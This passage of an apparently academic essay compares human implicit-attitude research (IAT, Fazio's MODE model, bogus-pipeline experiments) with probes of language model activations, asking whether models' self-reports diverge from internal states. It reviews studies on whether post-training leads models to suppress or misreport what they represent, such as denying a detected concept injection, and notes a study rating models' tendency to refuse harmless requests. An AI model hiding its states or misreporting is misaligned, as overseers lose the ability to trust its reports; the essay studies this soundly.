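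Feraco then added a general attitude factor above the implicit and explicit ones. In this model the implicit factor no longer predicted discrimination significantly on its own (.09, p = .23), while the explicit factor still did (.60). The simulation is sound, but this second result is doubtful. For the relations between the implicit, explicit and discrimination factors, his printed code has eight unknowns but only six variances and covariances to estimate them from. Without a further constraint, many different sets of estimates would fit equally well, and in some of them the implicit factor would matter more.

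### The replies to Schimmack

In 2021 Schimmack published a version of his 2019 argument in a journal, and two groups replied in the same issue. Vianello and Bar-Anan defended the IAT as a measure of automatic judgement. Benedek Kurdi, Kate Ratliff and William Cunningham, who was lead author of the 2001 study, argued that Schimmack's results were compatible with several existing theories of what the IAT measures. If "implicit" means automatic, direct and indirect measures can reflect the same underlying attitude, and the IAT can still capture how that attitude operates when people have no time to deliberate. Similarly, a smoker's craving and his report of it would presumably share a factor.

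This reply is a partial concession. It does not require people to have a second attitude, and it is hard to reconcile with the stronger idea that the IAT reveals something people cannot report. Schimmack was mainly criticizing that stronger idea, so the two sides are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests.

Kurdi, Ratliff and Cunningham also argued that researchers should look beyond correlations between measures when they judge the IAT's validity. Earlier factor models support this argument. Data from Cunningham and colleagues' 93 students and Axt and colleagues' 2,114 adults both yielded one factor or two, depending on what the analyst counted as method variance. A larger sample makes the estimated correlations more precise but doesn't show what the IATs share. Experiments can show more, because researchers can change one thing, such as the information people have about a group or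 the time they have to answer, and see whether one or both measures change.

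## Measurement error in probes, and correlations for a single model

Suppose a language model has a single evaluation of some object, and a probe and a self-report disagree about it. By analogy with the human case, the simplest explanation is that at least one of them measures the evaluation badly. With people, psychologists can estimate how much random error contributes, because someone who takes the IAT twice gets two different scores. A probe has hardly any error of this kind, because a model that reads the same text twice produces almost exactly the same activations, and so the probe gives almost exactly the same score.

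Repeated runs of the same classifier can give slightly different results. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) ran a classifier twice on a model's activations for 8,552 pairs of replies. The classification changed for 311 pairs, most of them close calls, and Kirin suspects that rounding caused the changes.

A probe can still be wrong in the same way every time, and neither averaging more readings nor applying the attenuation formula would correct that. Researchers therefore mostly need to find out what the probe has learned to detect.

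### Information a model holds and information it uses

A property is decodable if a probe can predict it from the activations on new texts. A model need not use a decodable property, as the weak steering results for Qwen-3.5-122B suggested. For example, when a model reads a request, its activations carry information about the request's language, length and politeness, but much of this may not affect what the model does.

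A flexible probe can also learn labels that reflect nothing of interest in the activations. In the late 2010s, researchers were training probes to read parts of speech from activations, and they took high accuracy as evidence that the models had learned grammar. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check, which they called a control task. They gave each word a random label, so that "dog" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3, and trained the same kind of probe on those labels. The probe could succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scored 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, its selectivity would be only five points, and the 97% would be weak evidence that the model had learned grammar.

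The probe could still memorise its training examples. The preference probe has a weight for each of the more than 5,000 entries in Gemma-3-27B's residual stream, but was fitted on only 4,000 tasks. Without a penalty on the weights, a linear probe with more weights than examples can usually match any labels on those examples, including random ones, so the result has to be checked on new tasks. Gilg and colleagues held out 1,000 tasks for choosing the strength of the penalty and a separate 1,000 for the test, and took the test utilities from an independent run of choices.

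Even on new tasks, a probe may predict choices from the content of the text alone. If a model nearly always prefers writing poems to formatting spreadsheets, anyone could predict its choices by reading the task descriptions. Gilg and colleagues therefore included a baseline that uses a text encoder, a separate model that turns a text into a vector. The important measure is the probe's margin over this baseline. Even a large margin would be ambiguous, because the larger model may simply represent the content of the task in more detail than the encoder does.

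### A preference probe after three corrections

Kirin's study shows how large these errors can be. It used a linear probe to predict which of two final replies in a conversation a person had preferred, based on the activations of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small model that passes every token through the same stack of layers four times. The conversations came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The first version of the paper reported 84.5% accuracy for this probe, and the third version reports 61.5%, where chance is 50%.

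| Classifier | First version | Third version | Main fault in the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe that compares the two replies | 84.5% | 61.5% | Mirror images of test examples in the training data |
| Linear probe that labels one reply at a time | 21.75% | 54.9% | The other reply from the pair often in the training data |
| Nonlinear evaluator | 95.2% | 64.7% | Preferred reply always first in the test |

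The third version adds three controls, one of which is to split the data by pair. The comparing probe works on the difference between the activations for the two replies. The first version made two examples from each pair, the preferred reply's activations minus the rejected reply's and the reverse, then divided the examples between training and test without keeping pairs together. If one example was (2, −1), the other was (−2, 1), and any linear probe without a constant that gets one right also gets the other right. So the probe could pass the test on a pair by memorising the pair's other example in training. Keeping each pair on one side of the split removed most of the apparent accuracy.

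The same mistake made the other linear probe look worse than chance. About 74% of its test replies were paired with a training reply from the same conversation that had the opposite label, and the probe tended to give the test reply its partner's label. The first version presented the resulting 21.75% as evidence that preference must exist in the model only as a comparison between replies, because a probe could not read it from a single reply. Kirin has withdrawn that argument.

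Another control is to score every pair in both orders. The nonlinear evaluator had learned to favour the first reply. It was right 94.9% of the time when Kirin repeated the original test, which always put the preferred reply first, but only 19.2% of the time when the preferred reply came second. Averaging its scores over both orders gives the 64.7%. The comparing probe could not have this bias, because swapping the replies exactly reverses its score.

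The remaining control, keeping the end of the conversation, corrects an error in the opposite direction. The two texts in a pair differ only in the final reply, but the second version of the paper cut conversations off after 384 tokens. For 649 of 8,000 test pairs, the probe received two identical inputs, and the analysis counted each as a mistake. In 34 of these pairs, the full texts were also identical. The second version reported 56.5% for the comparing probe, which was four or five points too low.

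The revised figure is much more believable. Picking the longer reply is right only 51.8% of the time, and combining length with the overall size of the activations gets 52.9%, so the probe detects something beyond these simple cues. But the labels record which reply a person chose, so the probe detects people's preferences, which a model can represent without sharing.

### How labels limit what a probe can contradict

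If Ouro said it preferred short replies and Kirin's probe scored long ones higher, the two would not conflict, because the probe estimates which replies people chose. The reverse problem arises when the probe's labels come from the model's own answers.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) trained such a probe in *AI Wellbeing*. They put pairs of past conversations into a model's context, formatted as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". They calculated a utility for each conversation from the answers, and for twelve models with public weights they trained linear probes to predict the utilities from the activations. The utilities fitted directly to the choices predicted 84.6% of the choices, and the probes' estimates predicted 82.9%. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes the method in detail.

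Ren and colleagues take this to show that the preferences are more than an artefact of the output text. The activations do contain enough information to predict the answer before anyone asks the question. But they also represent the conversation, and if a model's choices depend systematically on whether a conversation was friendly or abusive, information about its tone would be enough to predict them. The small gap between 82.9% and 84.6% is not independent support for the choices either, because the researchers fitted the probe to reproduce them.

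A probe can check a self-report independently only if its labels come from something other than the model's answers about itself. Han and colleagues, whose work Williams also reviews, used labels from a maze task. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to move through a grid where one emoji earned a reward and another a penalty, and found directions in its activations that corresponded to paths ending on each emoji.

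### Probes outside their training texts

In a harder test, the maze directions also tracked success and failure on unrelated tasks, including mathematics problems, although no mathematics problems were used to find them. This is encouraging because a probe can easily fail on texts unlike those used to build it. Its direction reflects every difference between the labelled texts. If the happy texts contained more exclamation marks, the probe might partly count exclamation marks. This would do no harm on similar texts, and might even help. But the probe would also give a furious message full of exclamation marks a high score for happiness, and the researcher could not tell from the score that it was wrong.

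The mood probes described earlier may have a problem of this sort. Martorell and Bianchi built them from activations averaged over whole answers, but studied the effect of a rating question by applying the probes to a single token, the start of the model's reply to it. The scores at that token differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from the scores at the same position after the user's real next message. A question about the length of the model's last response shifted the scores just as far.

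Martorell and Bianchi conclude that asking any such question changes the state they are trying to measure. That is possible, but it would be strange for a mood to shift by three standard deviations because someone asked about length. A simpler explanation is that the probes partly respond to the form of the question, since both questions ask for only a number. The probe scores after the rating question still contain some relevant information. An increase of one standard deviation in probe score went with an increase in rating of 0.09 to 0.33 standard deviations when the probe was read after the rating question, compared with 0.01 to 0.07 when it was read after the question about length.

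They also tested the probes in two ways without ratings. When they told the models to respond in, for example, the happiest way possible, the probe scores moved in the right direction in all 32 combinations of model and state. But they had used similar instructions to make the training texts, so this shows little about moods the models weren't told to express. Steering is better evidence. It changed replies to ordinary messages enough that another model could tell which of two replies had been steered towards the named state, with a median accuracy of 82%.

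### Correlations across people, models, prompts and turns

Even with a perfect probe, it would be unclear what to compare with the human correlation of .24. That figure runs across people, each of whom contributes one indirect score and one self-report. One model with one score on each measure has no correlation at all. A researcher can take repeated readings from it, over different prompts or over the turns of a conversation, or can test many models and treat each as a person. The answers can differ completely, as in this invented example with three readings from each of three models:

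| Model | Probe scores | Ratings | Correlation within the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 7, 8, 9 | +1 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 | +1 |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3 | +1 |

Within each model, the rating rises by one point whenever the probe score does. But if the researcher pools all nine pairs, the correlation is −0.8. The probe scores and the ratings each have a mean of 5 and squared deviations that add up to 60. The products of the paired deviations add up to −48, and −48/60 is −0.8. Differences between the models' averages contribute −54 to the −48, and movements within models contribute +6. If the researcher uses only the averages, (2, 8), (5, 5) and (8, 2), the correlation is −1.

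These figures are all calculated correctly. A researcher needs the correlation within model B to learn whether B's ratings reveal changes in the state that the probe measures. Comparing the models' averages shows whether the model with the highest rating also has the highest probe score, but the averages are hard to interpret. Each probe uses a different model's activations and has its own scale, so a score of 7 in model C doesn't necessarily indicate more of that state than a 3 in model A. Ratings have a similar problem if training made one model more positive about everything. Subtracting each model's average rating and average probe score before pooling the data avoids both problems, and in this example it changes the correlation from −0.8 to +1.

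Martorell and Bianchi's ten-turn conversations show this change of sign. Over the ten turns, the average wellbeing probe score fell while the average rating rose. But once they allowed for the trend over turns, responses with higher probe scores than expected for their turn tended to get slightly higher ratings in all eight models, by 0.05 to 0.18 standard deviations. For the other three states, only 9 of 24 associations were significant, and two of those were negative. Even where the association was positive and significant, it was weak. Across all four states, the probe explained an average of 2.0% of the variance in the ratings in those cases, a correlation of about .14.

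Correlations across prompts tend to be much higher, and comparing them with the human .24 would be a mistake. The correlation of 0.87 between Gemma's predicted and measured utilities is computed across tasks within one model. Its closest human counterpart is the .86 that Nosek and Smyth found between average scores across seven topics. When items range from very attractive to very unattractive, even rough measures will rank them similarly.

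### A study with 25 models as units

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) has the design closest to the human studies, with one self-report score per model on each trait. It compares self-reports with behaviour and has no probes, but it shows how to correct for reliability when the units are models.

Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about tendencies such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. Answers to 100 of the items were used to score each model on five traits. Each model also answered 20 ordinary prompts five times, for 2,500 responses in total, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 responses for the same traits. On average, the models' self-reported scores correlated at .09 with people's ratings, with a 95% interval from −.07 to .18.

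| Trait | Correlation of self-report with human ratings | Reliability of the human ratings | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .47 | .26 |
| Deference | −.10 | .31 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .62 | −.18 |
| Boldness | .10 | .50 | .14 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .31 | .71 |

The correction matters a great deal for verbosity, where unreliable ratings may have hidden a fairly strong relationship, although the uncorrected correlation of .40 has an interval from −.18 to .70. The correction does not reveal a similar relationship for the other four traits. Guardedness is the clearest example, because people's ratings of it were the most reliable and the correlation was still slightly negative. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The individual correlations are imprecise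 because there were only 25 models, some from the same developer, but leaving out any one developer's models did not change the conclusions.

Random error in the questionnaire is an unlikely explanation, because the models' scores were very stable from run to run, with correlations of at least .965. But when Contreras measured the same tendencies with short scenarios instead of direct statements, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the questionnaire, with an average correlation of −.07 between the two formats. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) distinguishes retest reliability from parallel-forms reliability, which is consistency between equivalent versions of a test. If the scenarios really are equivalent to the questionnaire, its parallel-forms reliability is poor despite its very high retest reliability. The correction in the table does not account for this, so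 a defender of "one disposition, measured badly" could still blame the wording of the items.

Plenty of other evidence shows that wording matters. Lin describes a case in which relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's moral preferences. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) found that answers to a wellbeing questionnaire generally changed when the prompts changed in form but not in meaning. It also found robust correlations between stated preferences and behaviour, but only in certain models, and more clearly in some conditions than in others. Contreras's low average may therefore not hold for all models and topics.

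### Agreement that rises with capability

Ren and colleagues found closer agreement. They asked models to choose between conversations and to rate how happy each conversation had made them, from 1 to 7. According to Williams, the ratings and the utilities from the choices correlated at .47 on average across 42 models, and the correlation was higher in larger and more capable models.

Lower measurement noise in larger models could explain the rise. Suppose the true correlation between the two measures is .6 in every model. If a small model's choices have a reliability of .4 and its ratings .5, the observed correlation will be about .27. If a large model's reliabilities are .8 and .9, it will be about .51. The observed correlation would nearly double even though the true correlation was the same. Some direct evidence supports this explanation. A single utility scale described the larger models'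 choices better, so those choices probably contained less noise.

Researchers could test the explanation by estimating both reliabilities for each model. They could compare utilities calculated from two halves of the choices, repeat the rating question in different words, and then correct each model's correlation for noise. If the corrected correlations were the same at every size, falling noise could explain the trend. If they still rose with size, something else would have to be changing too. For example, larger models might have better access to a state of their own, or might be better at working out which conversations a friendly assistant would say it enjoyed. Williams considers role-play and simple judgements of value possible alternative explanations for results like these.

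It matters more that both measures are direct. Asking a model which conversation made it happier is still asking about its happiness, even though it answers with a choice instead of a number. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar criticism, that two of the three main measures in the study rely on self-report or forced choice. The correlation between these measures is like the correlation between two questionnaires given to people, and we would learn little about the IAT if that correlation rose.

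Ren and colleagues do have evidence beyond correlation. They optimised texts and images only to win the forced choices, and according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* page, these "euphorics" also raised the models' ratings and made their responses more positive. They see this as a sign of a shared construct. But a model that simply recognised pleasant content could also favour it in the forced choices and give higher ratings. One of the texts describes warm sunlight, children's laughter and fresh bread. The images look like noise to people, but models described them as showing kittens, baby pandas and smiling faces.

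The trend with size has so far not appeared when one of the measures is a probe. Martorell and Bianchi found that the association between ratings and probe readings taken before the question did not improve between 1 and 27 billion parameters. This evidence is limited because it comes from seven models in two families, all smaller than the frontier models that Ren and colleagues included. Even so, less noise in the ratings could not have raised the observed correlation much. If the true correlation between probe and rating were .14, and the probe had no random error, raising the reliability of the ratings from .5 to .9 would increase the observed correlation only from .10 to .13.

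## One attitude, changed on its way to the report

Direct and indirect measures can disagree even if both work well. A person may have a single attitude towards something and react to it as the indirect measure indicates, but then report something else. Russell Fazio's MODE model ("Motivation and Opportunity as Determinants") explains how. He published it in 1990, eight years before the IAT, as a theory of when attitudes guide behaviour.

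### The MODE model

In MODE, an attitude is an association in memory between an object and an evaluation of it. These associations vary in strength, and some barely exist. Few people have any attitude to a particular window pane, for example, so most would have to make up an answer if asked. When an association is strong, just seeing the object brings the evaluation to mind. The evaluation then affects how the person sees the object and what they do, unless they stop to deliberate.

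Deliberation takes effort, so people need a motive for it, such as wanting to be accurate, to be liked or to avoid prejudice. They also need the opportunity: enough time and energy, and behaviour they can control. If either the motive or the opportunity is missing, the automatic evaluation largely determines their response.

Olson and Fazio apply this to attitude measures by treating a questionnaire answer as another behaviour. The answer starts from the same evaluation that a priming task measures, but people can usually take time to correct their answer. On this view, no second attitude is needed to explain why the two measures differ.

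Olson and Fazio use diagrams instead of equations, but a simple formula captures the idea:

r = a + c × (t − a)

Here r is the reported attitude, a is the automatic evaluation, t is the answer the person thinks they should give, and c is the amount of correction. If c is 0, because the person lacks the motive or opportunity to correct, they report a. If c is 1, they report t regardless of a. Someone with an automatic evaluation of −2 who thinks they should answer 1 and corrects halfway (c = 0.5) would report −0.5.

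Correction lowers the correlation between measures only if people differ in how much they correct or in what they aim for. If everyone corrected halfway towards the same answer, the average report would move but the correlation would still be perfect.

Motivated people can also correct too much. Suppose three unmotivated people have automatic evaluations of −2, −1 and 0, and report exactly those. Three motivated people have the same evaluations and aim to report 0, but they correct twice as much as they need to and report 2, 1 and 0. The correlation between evaluations and reports is +1 in the first group, −1 in the second, and zero across all six people. So the correlation can be zero even when every report depends on the automatic evaluation.

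Some people do seem to overcorrect. In a 1997 study by Bridget Dunton and Fazio, priming scores agreed with the Modern Racism Scale among White participants who were relatively unconcerned about acting prejudiced. Among the most concerned, people with more negative priming scores tended to give less prejudiced answers.

### When the measures should disagree

MODE predicts that implicit and explicit measures will agree well on topics where people have nothing to hide. For instance, priming tasks and ratings both show that people prefer puppies to cockroaches. The measures should also agree better when people answer in a hurry, and one study of self-esteem found that they do.

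Behaviour that people cannot easily control should follow the indirect measure, even when their intentions are good. Tamara Towles-Schwen and Fazio tested this with first-year students at Indiana University whom the housing office had randomly assigned to share a room with someone of another race. White students took a priming test early in the year, and the pairs lived together for 24 to 252 days. Pairs tended to last longer when the White student's test score was more positive towards Black people. The student's motivation to avoid prejudice made no difference, presumably because people cannot monitor their behaviour all day in a shared bedroom.

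Two other studies fit the theory less well. White participants had plenty of time to judge an essay or a job application by a Black person. Their priming scores predicted their judgments, and their motivation to avoid prejudice did not weaken that relationship. Olson and Fazio suggest that participants were busy with the details and never suspected that race was influencing them. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because when motivation has no effect, a defender can say either that people had no opportunity to correct themselves or that nothing triggered the motive.

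The way Fazio's group measures motivation has a similar problem. Their questionnaire gives separate scores for concern about acting prejudiced and for restraint to avoid disputes, so each study has two chances to find the expected effect. The relationship between priming scores and judgments sometimes depended on concern and sometimes on restraint. Olson and Fazio offer an explanation for this pattern but call it speculative.

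### Priming scores and the Modern Racism Scale

Fazio, Jackson and colleagues (1995) compared the two kinds of measure in *Variability in Automatic Activation as an Unobtrusive Measure of Racial Attitudes*. They used students who scored in the top and bottom tenths of a group of 479 on the Modern Racism Scale. In their first study, 45 White and 8 Black students took the priming test. On average, White students reacted more negatively to Black faces than to White ones, and Black students did the reverse.

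Among the White students, those with high scores on the Modern Racism Scale reacted no more negatively to Black faces than those with low scores. Both measures were still related to other responses, including some about the 1992 acquittal of four White police officers who had beaten Rodney King, a Black motorist, and about the riots that followed.

| Response | Correlation with priming score | Correlation with Modern Racism Scale group |
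|---|---|---|
| Friendliness and interest, as rated by a Black experimenter | .31 | −.09 |
| Thinking the verdict unjust and Black people's anger justified | −.06 | −.53 |
| Holding White people more responsible than Black people for the riots | .32 | −.41 |
| Finding Black faces relatively attractive | .18 | −.35 |

High priming scores indicate a favourable reaction to Black people, while high scores on the Modern Racism Scale indicate prejudice. If the measures are valid, the correlations should be positive in the first column and negative in the second.

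According to MODE, the first two rows differ because people can think about what to say about a verdict more easily than they can control their eye contact and smiling. But the Modern Racism Scale and the verdict questions both ask for political opinions about race, so they would probably correlate even if nobody were hiding anything. Two separate attitudes would also produce this pattern. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval for the .31 correlation is wide, from about .02 to .55.

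The later studies in the paper are more relevant to editing. In one, the relationship between priming scores and the Modern Racism Scale depended on people's motivation to control prejudice. Another showed that people can easily adjust their answers on the scale, since White participants reported less prejudice when the experimenter was Black. Meeting the experimenter is unlikely to have changed their underlying attitudes.

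### The bogus pipeline

A more direct test is to remove people's reason for editing their reports. In a bogus pipeline experiment, researchers convince people that a machine can detect their true attitudes, so they see no point in hiding them. *How Dissociated Are Implicit and Explicit Racial Attitudes?* (Nier, 2005) used the IAT as the machine.

He gave 112 White students the race IAT and six items from the Modern Racism Scale, which they had also completed some weeks earlier. One group watched a television report on the IAT's accuracy and heard the experimenter describe the test as the closest thing psychologists had to a lie detector. The experimenter told another group that the test was a poor measure of racial attitudes, and told the rest nothing about its accuracy.

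| What students heard about the IAT | Modern Racism score before | Modern Racism score in the laboratory | Correlation with the IAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is accurate | 2.30 | 3.55 | .51 |
| It is inaccurate | 2.13 | 2.96 | .18 |
| Nothing | 2.02 | 1.82 | .14 |

The scale runs from 1 to 7, with higher scores meaning more prejudice. IAT scores were similar in all three groups, so the stronger correlation came from differences in the questionnaire answers. Students probably didn't produce it by noticing their slow responses on the IAT and adjusting their answers to match, because the correlation in the "accurate" group was .53 when the IAT came last and .46 when it came first.

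Correcting for random error gives a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement honesty and measurement error could explain together. With Nier's reliabilities of .86 for the questionnaire and .50 for the IAT score, the correlation of .14 rises to about .21 and the correlation of .51 to about .78. If these estimates are right, random error alone explains little of the disagreement under normal conditions, but honesty and error together explain most of it.

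The estimates are very uncertain, though. The 95% interval for the .51 correlation is about .24 to .71 before any correction. In pairwise comparisons, the "accurate" group's correlation was significantly higher than the others only on one-tailed tests. A regression comparing that group with the other two combined gave a clearer result (p = .03). Nier also found somewhat weaker effects when he used the D score.

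A bigger problem is that Nier, following a recommendation in the bogus-pipeline literature, told the first two groups to give the answers that "the computer would predict" rather than their own. A student could expect the computer to classify her as prejudiced, answer accordingly, and still sincerely reject the statements. Other research suggests that people can predict their IAT results fairly well even when their ordinary self-reports correlate weakly with those results. The group told that the IAT was inaccurate had the same instruction and showed no strong correlation, but its members had much less reason to think about their real reactions when guessing the test's output.

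So Nier's experiment is decent evidence that people have some access to what the IAT measures, but weaker evidence that they normally hide it. Olson, Fazio and Anthony Hermann avoided the problem in an experiment on self-esteem by urging participants to be honest and neither boastful nor modest. These participants' self-ratings agreed better with the IAT than a control group's did.

### How much editing explains

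If editing were the main reason for low correlations, they should be lowest on the most sensitive topics. Olson and Fazio cite Nosek's study and the meta-analysis by Hofmann, Gawronski and colleagues in support of MODE. Nosek's results fit this prediction, but the meta-analysis supports MODE only partly. Its summary lists spontaneous answering as a moderator, which fits MODE's claim about opportunity, but it does not list social desirability.

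Olson and Fazio mention abortion among the sensitive topics on which an early priming study found poor agreement between implicit and explicit measures, but of the 57 topics in Nosek's study, it had the highest correlation between the two. Perhaps people feel free to express a view on abortion because they know many others share it. If so, researchers need to measure how motivated people are to hide their attitudes on each topic instead of guessing from how controversial the topic sounds.

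Motivated editing probably explains much of why people report less racial prejudice than indirect measures suggest, and part of why self-reports and indirect measures correlate weakly on that topic. It is less convincing as a general explanation.

### A language model that represents one thing and says another

The equivalent claim about a language model is that its activations represent a state accurately but training has changed its self-reports. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to be a helpful assistant, and this post-training discourages some answers. It could lead a model to deny a preference or make flattering predictions about its own behaviour.

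Post-training takes the place of MODE's motivation, but opportunity is harder to translate. A person in a hurry may fail to correct an answer, whereas the effects of training are built into a model's weights and apply every time it runs. We therefore have no particular reason to expect a model to answer more candidly when it has to reply immediately.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, made an early attempt to find hidden preferences. They asked models harmless questions such as whether "sad" or "happy" was more positive, and trained a probe on the difference between the activations for the two words:

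log(p / (1 − p)) = w · (h₁ − h₂)

Here p is the probability that the model prefers the first word, h₁ and h₂ are the activations for the two words, and w is a list of learned weights. For the seven models that could answer reliably, the labels came from their own answers. Tang and colleagues then applied the probes to questions that models often declined to answer, such as which of two countries was more positive. Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, gave no answer, but its probe ranked European countries above African ones and left-wing politics above right-wing.

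They conclude that post-training does not necessarily remove bias from a model's activations. That may well be true, but the probe gives a preference for every pair, even if the model has none. The names of African countries also share many features unrelated to evaluation, so many directions in activation space would separate them from European ones. Testing whether the probe favours one group more than half the time does not rule out that its result reflects those features. Comparing the probe with random directions would be more informative. Mistral also declined to answer, so there was no rating that could disagree with the probe's result.

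### Motives in a whistleblowing story

In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) compared probe scores with actual ratings, using preregistered hypotheses and decision rules. The ratings were of a fictional character's motives, so they were not self-reports. The character, Dr Bauer, learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never took place. He either keeps quiet or tells the clinic's compliance office (internal disclosure), the authorities (external disclosure) or a newspaper (public disclosure).

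The model, Google's Gemma 4 12B, rated twelve statements about why Dr Bauer acted as he did, each from 1 to 6. The statements covered duty, concern for others, self-interest and intent to harm. The prompt instructed Gemma to answer as a survey respondent of a given age and gender, which makes the ratings even less like a self-report.

When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, Gemma rated him 0.87 to 1.16 points higher than people did on concern for others, and 0.87 to 1.24 points lower on self-interest. It also rated intent to harm lower than people did in every version of the story. Wu and Shi wanted to know whether Gemma represented little malice or had learned not to mention it.

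They wrote short texts about 70 everyday events, with four versions of each that differed only in the stated motive, and trained a probe for each motive. They then read the probe and the rating at the same token, just before Gemma would print its answer. The rating was an expected value over the six possible digits. To compare the two, they put both on a common scale:

index = (score − average for texts with the opposite motive) / (average for texts with the motive − average for texts with the opposite motive)

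A text that states the motive should score about 1, and a text that states the opposite should score about 0. Intent to harm counts as the opposite of duty, and self-interest as the opposite of concern for others. The registered test used the two conditions in the table. A positive difference means Gemma reported more of a motive than the probe detected. A negative difference means it reported less, which could mean suppression.

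| Motive | Disclosure | Probe | Rating | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Internal | 0.69 | 1.18 | +0.49 | 0.28 to 0.70 |
| Duty | External | 0.66 | 1.26 | +0.61 | 0.40 to 0.84 |
| Concern for others | Internal | 0.05 | 0.79 | +0.74 | 0.58 to 0.97 |
| Concern for others | External | 0.08 | 0.75 | +0.67 | 0.49 to 0.87 |
| Self-interest | Internal | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.21 to 0.13 |
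| Self-interest | External | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.03 | −0.20 to 0.15 |
| Intent to harm | Internal | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.12 | −0.12 to 0.06 |
| Intent to harm | External | 0.16 | 0.01 | −0.15 | −0.15 to 0.06 |

Wu and Shi conclude that Gemma represents little malice to begin with, rather than suppressing malicious motives, and that it reports more virtue than it represents.

### Did Gemma suppress malice?

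The intervals for intent to harm are odd, because each estimate is exactly at the lower end of its interval. Wu and Shi drew new samples from the 70 events 10,000 times, refitted the probe each time, and took the middle 95% of the results. Nearly all the new samples therefore gave a less negative difference than the original data, so the resampling itself seems to push the difference upwards.

The basic bootstrap, a common way to allow for this, reflects the interval around the estimate. It would give −0.30 to −0.12 for internal disclosure and −0.36 to −0.15 for external disclosure, both excluding zero. Neither method is very reliable when the samples are this lopsided. Wu and Shi followed their registered rule, but the data do not show that suppression was absent.

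A difference of 0.12 to 0.15 corresponds to roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points on the six-point scale. Suppression of that size could explain around half of the gap between Gemma's ratings of intent to harm and people's, which were about 0.7 points higher on average.

Some of the control tests support Wu and Shi's conclusion. When they added a sentence that gave Dr Bauer a grudge against his colleague, intent to harm rose by 0.24 on the probe and 0.20 in the ratings. In a similar story about an insurance company, Gemma completed a sentence about the character's reasons in its own words. It mentioned a wish to harm in at most 1% of completions, compared with 9% to 16% of people's answers. Adding a grudge raised Gemma's rate to between 55% and 93%. A model with a strong trained reluctance to mention malice probably wouldn't change its answers so easily.

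The controls give less support to the self-interest probe. Adding a sentence about a rivalry for a position raised Gemma's rating of self-interest by 0.50 but the probe score by only 0.03. If the probe misses self-interest that the story only implies, its low score on the original story is weak evidence that Gemma represents none.

There is also slight evidence of suppression when the story states that Dr Bauer wanted to harm his colleague. The probe score was at least 0.90 in every condition, but the rating was as low as 0.52 in one. Training could explain this gap, or the stated motive may make little sense in some versions, such as the one where he keeps quiet about the fraud.

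### Did Gemma exaggerate virtue?

The differences for duty and concern for others are much larger, and their intervals are well above zero. But they do not necessarily show that Gemma described the person as more virtuous in its answers than it represented him internally. Each training text stated only one motive, so the probes learned to tell the motives apart. A probe for concern might give a low score to someone who seems to act out of duty, even if Gemma represents him as caring about patients too. In its ratings, Gemma could agree with both statements.

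The comparison also assumes that ratings rise in proportion to what Gemma represents. Gemma might instead agree strongly once the evidence of duty passes some threshold, as a person might give the top rating to "he wanted to do the right thing" without thinking that duty was his only motive.

Steering supports this interpretation for duty. Wu and Shi steered Gemma at the answer token, along the difference between the average activations for two opposite motives. As they steered it away from duty, its duty rating hardly changed until they reached about 80% of the full difference, and then fell steeply. Steering it away from concern for others lowered its rating for that motive smoothly, and the rating reached the human level at 27% of the difference.

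Steering towards intent to harm also brought Gemma's rating of that motive up to the human level, but it raised self-interest almost as much and pushed concern for others further above the human level. The steering directions evidently affect more than one motive. They also differ from the directions the probes use. When Wu and Shi steered along the probe weights for intent to harm, moderate pushes had almost no effect and very large ones stopped Gemma from answering with a digit. Steering shows that Gemma's ratings depend on something related to motives, but not that they depend on exactly what the probes measure.

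The best test of whether training changed the report would compare Gemma before and after post-training. Wu and Shi planned this comparison, but it was uninformative because the earlier version's ratings barely distinguished between opposite motives. The earlier version's probe scores for intent to harm were no higher than the finished model's, so there is no sign that post-training removed malice from the activations.

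### Denials about the model itself

Two other studies from 2026 come closer to self-report. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a concept into a model's activations during an earlier part of a conversation, then asked the model whether a concept had been injected. The model answered no, but its activations showed that it had detected the injection. If the model edited its report, we would expect this information to be present in its activations but missing from its answer. But the model may instead have learned from human writing that language models cannot notice such things, and may answer no by default.

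Kaiser and Enderby used classifiers trained on activations to test whether models that deny being sentient represent those denials as false, and found no clear evidence that the models do. This counts against the idea that training has taught these models to hide a belief in their own sentience, but only if classifiers that work on other statements also work on statements about the model. The study also tests only what the models represent as true, not whether they are sentient.

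### Telling an edited report from one that never used the state

Suppose a probe suggests that a model dislikes some tasks, but the model says it enjoys all of them. Training may have taught it to hide the dislike. Or the model may say "I enjoy it" about everything because that is how assistants talk, without using the state. In the formula for MODE, a completely corrected report (c = 1) no longer depends on the automatic evaluation, so the two cases look the same under normal conditions.

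Researchers would have to weaken the correction, as Nier tried to do with the bogus pipeline. They could test the model before post-training, or ask it to describe how another assistant would feel about the tasks. If the original report was edited, the new ratings should begin to follow the probe. A change in the average rating would not be enough, as this invented example shows:

| Task | Probe score | Normal rating | New rating if the report was edited | New rating if it never used the state |
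|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
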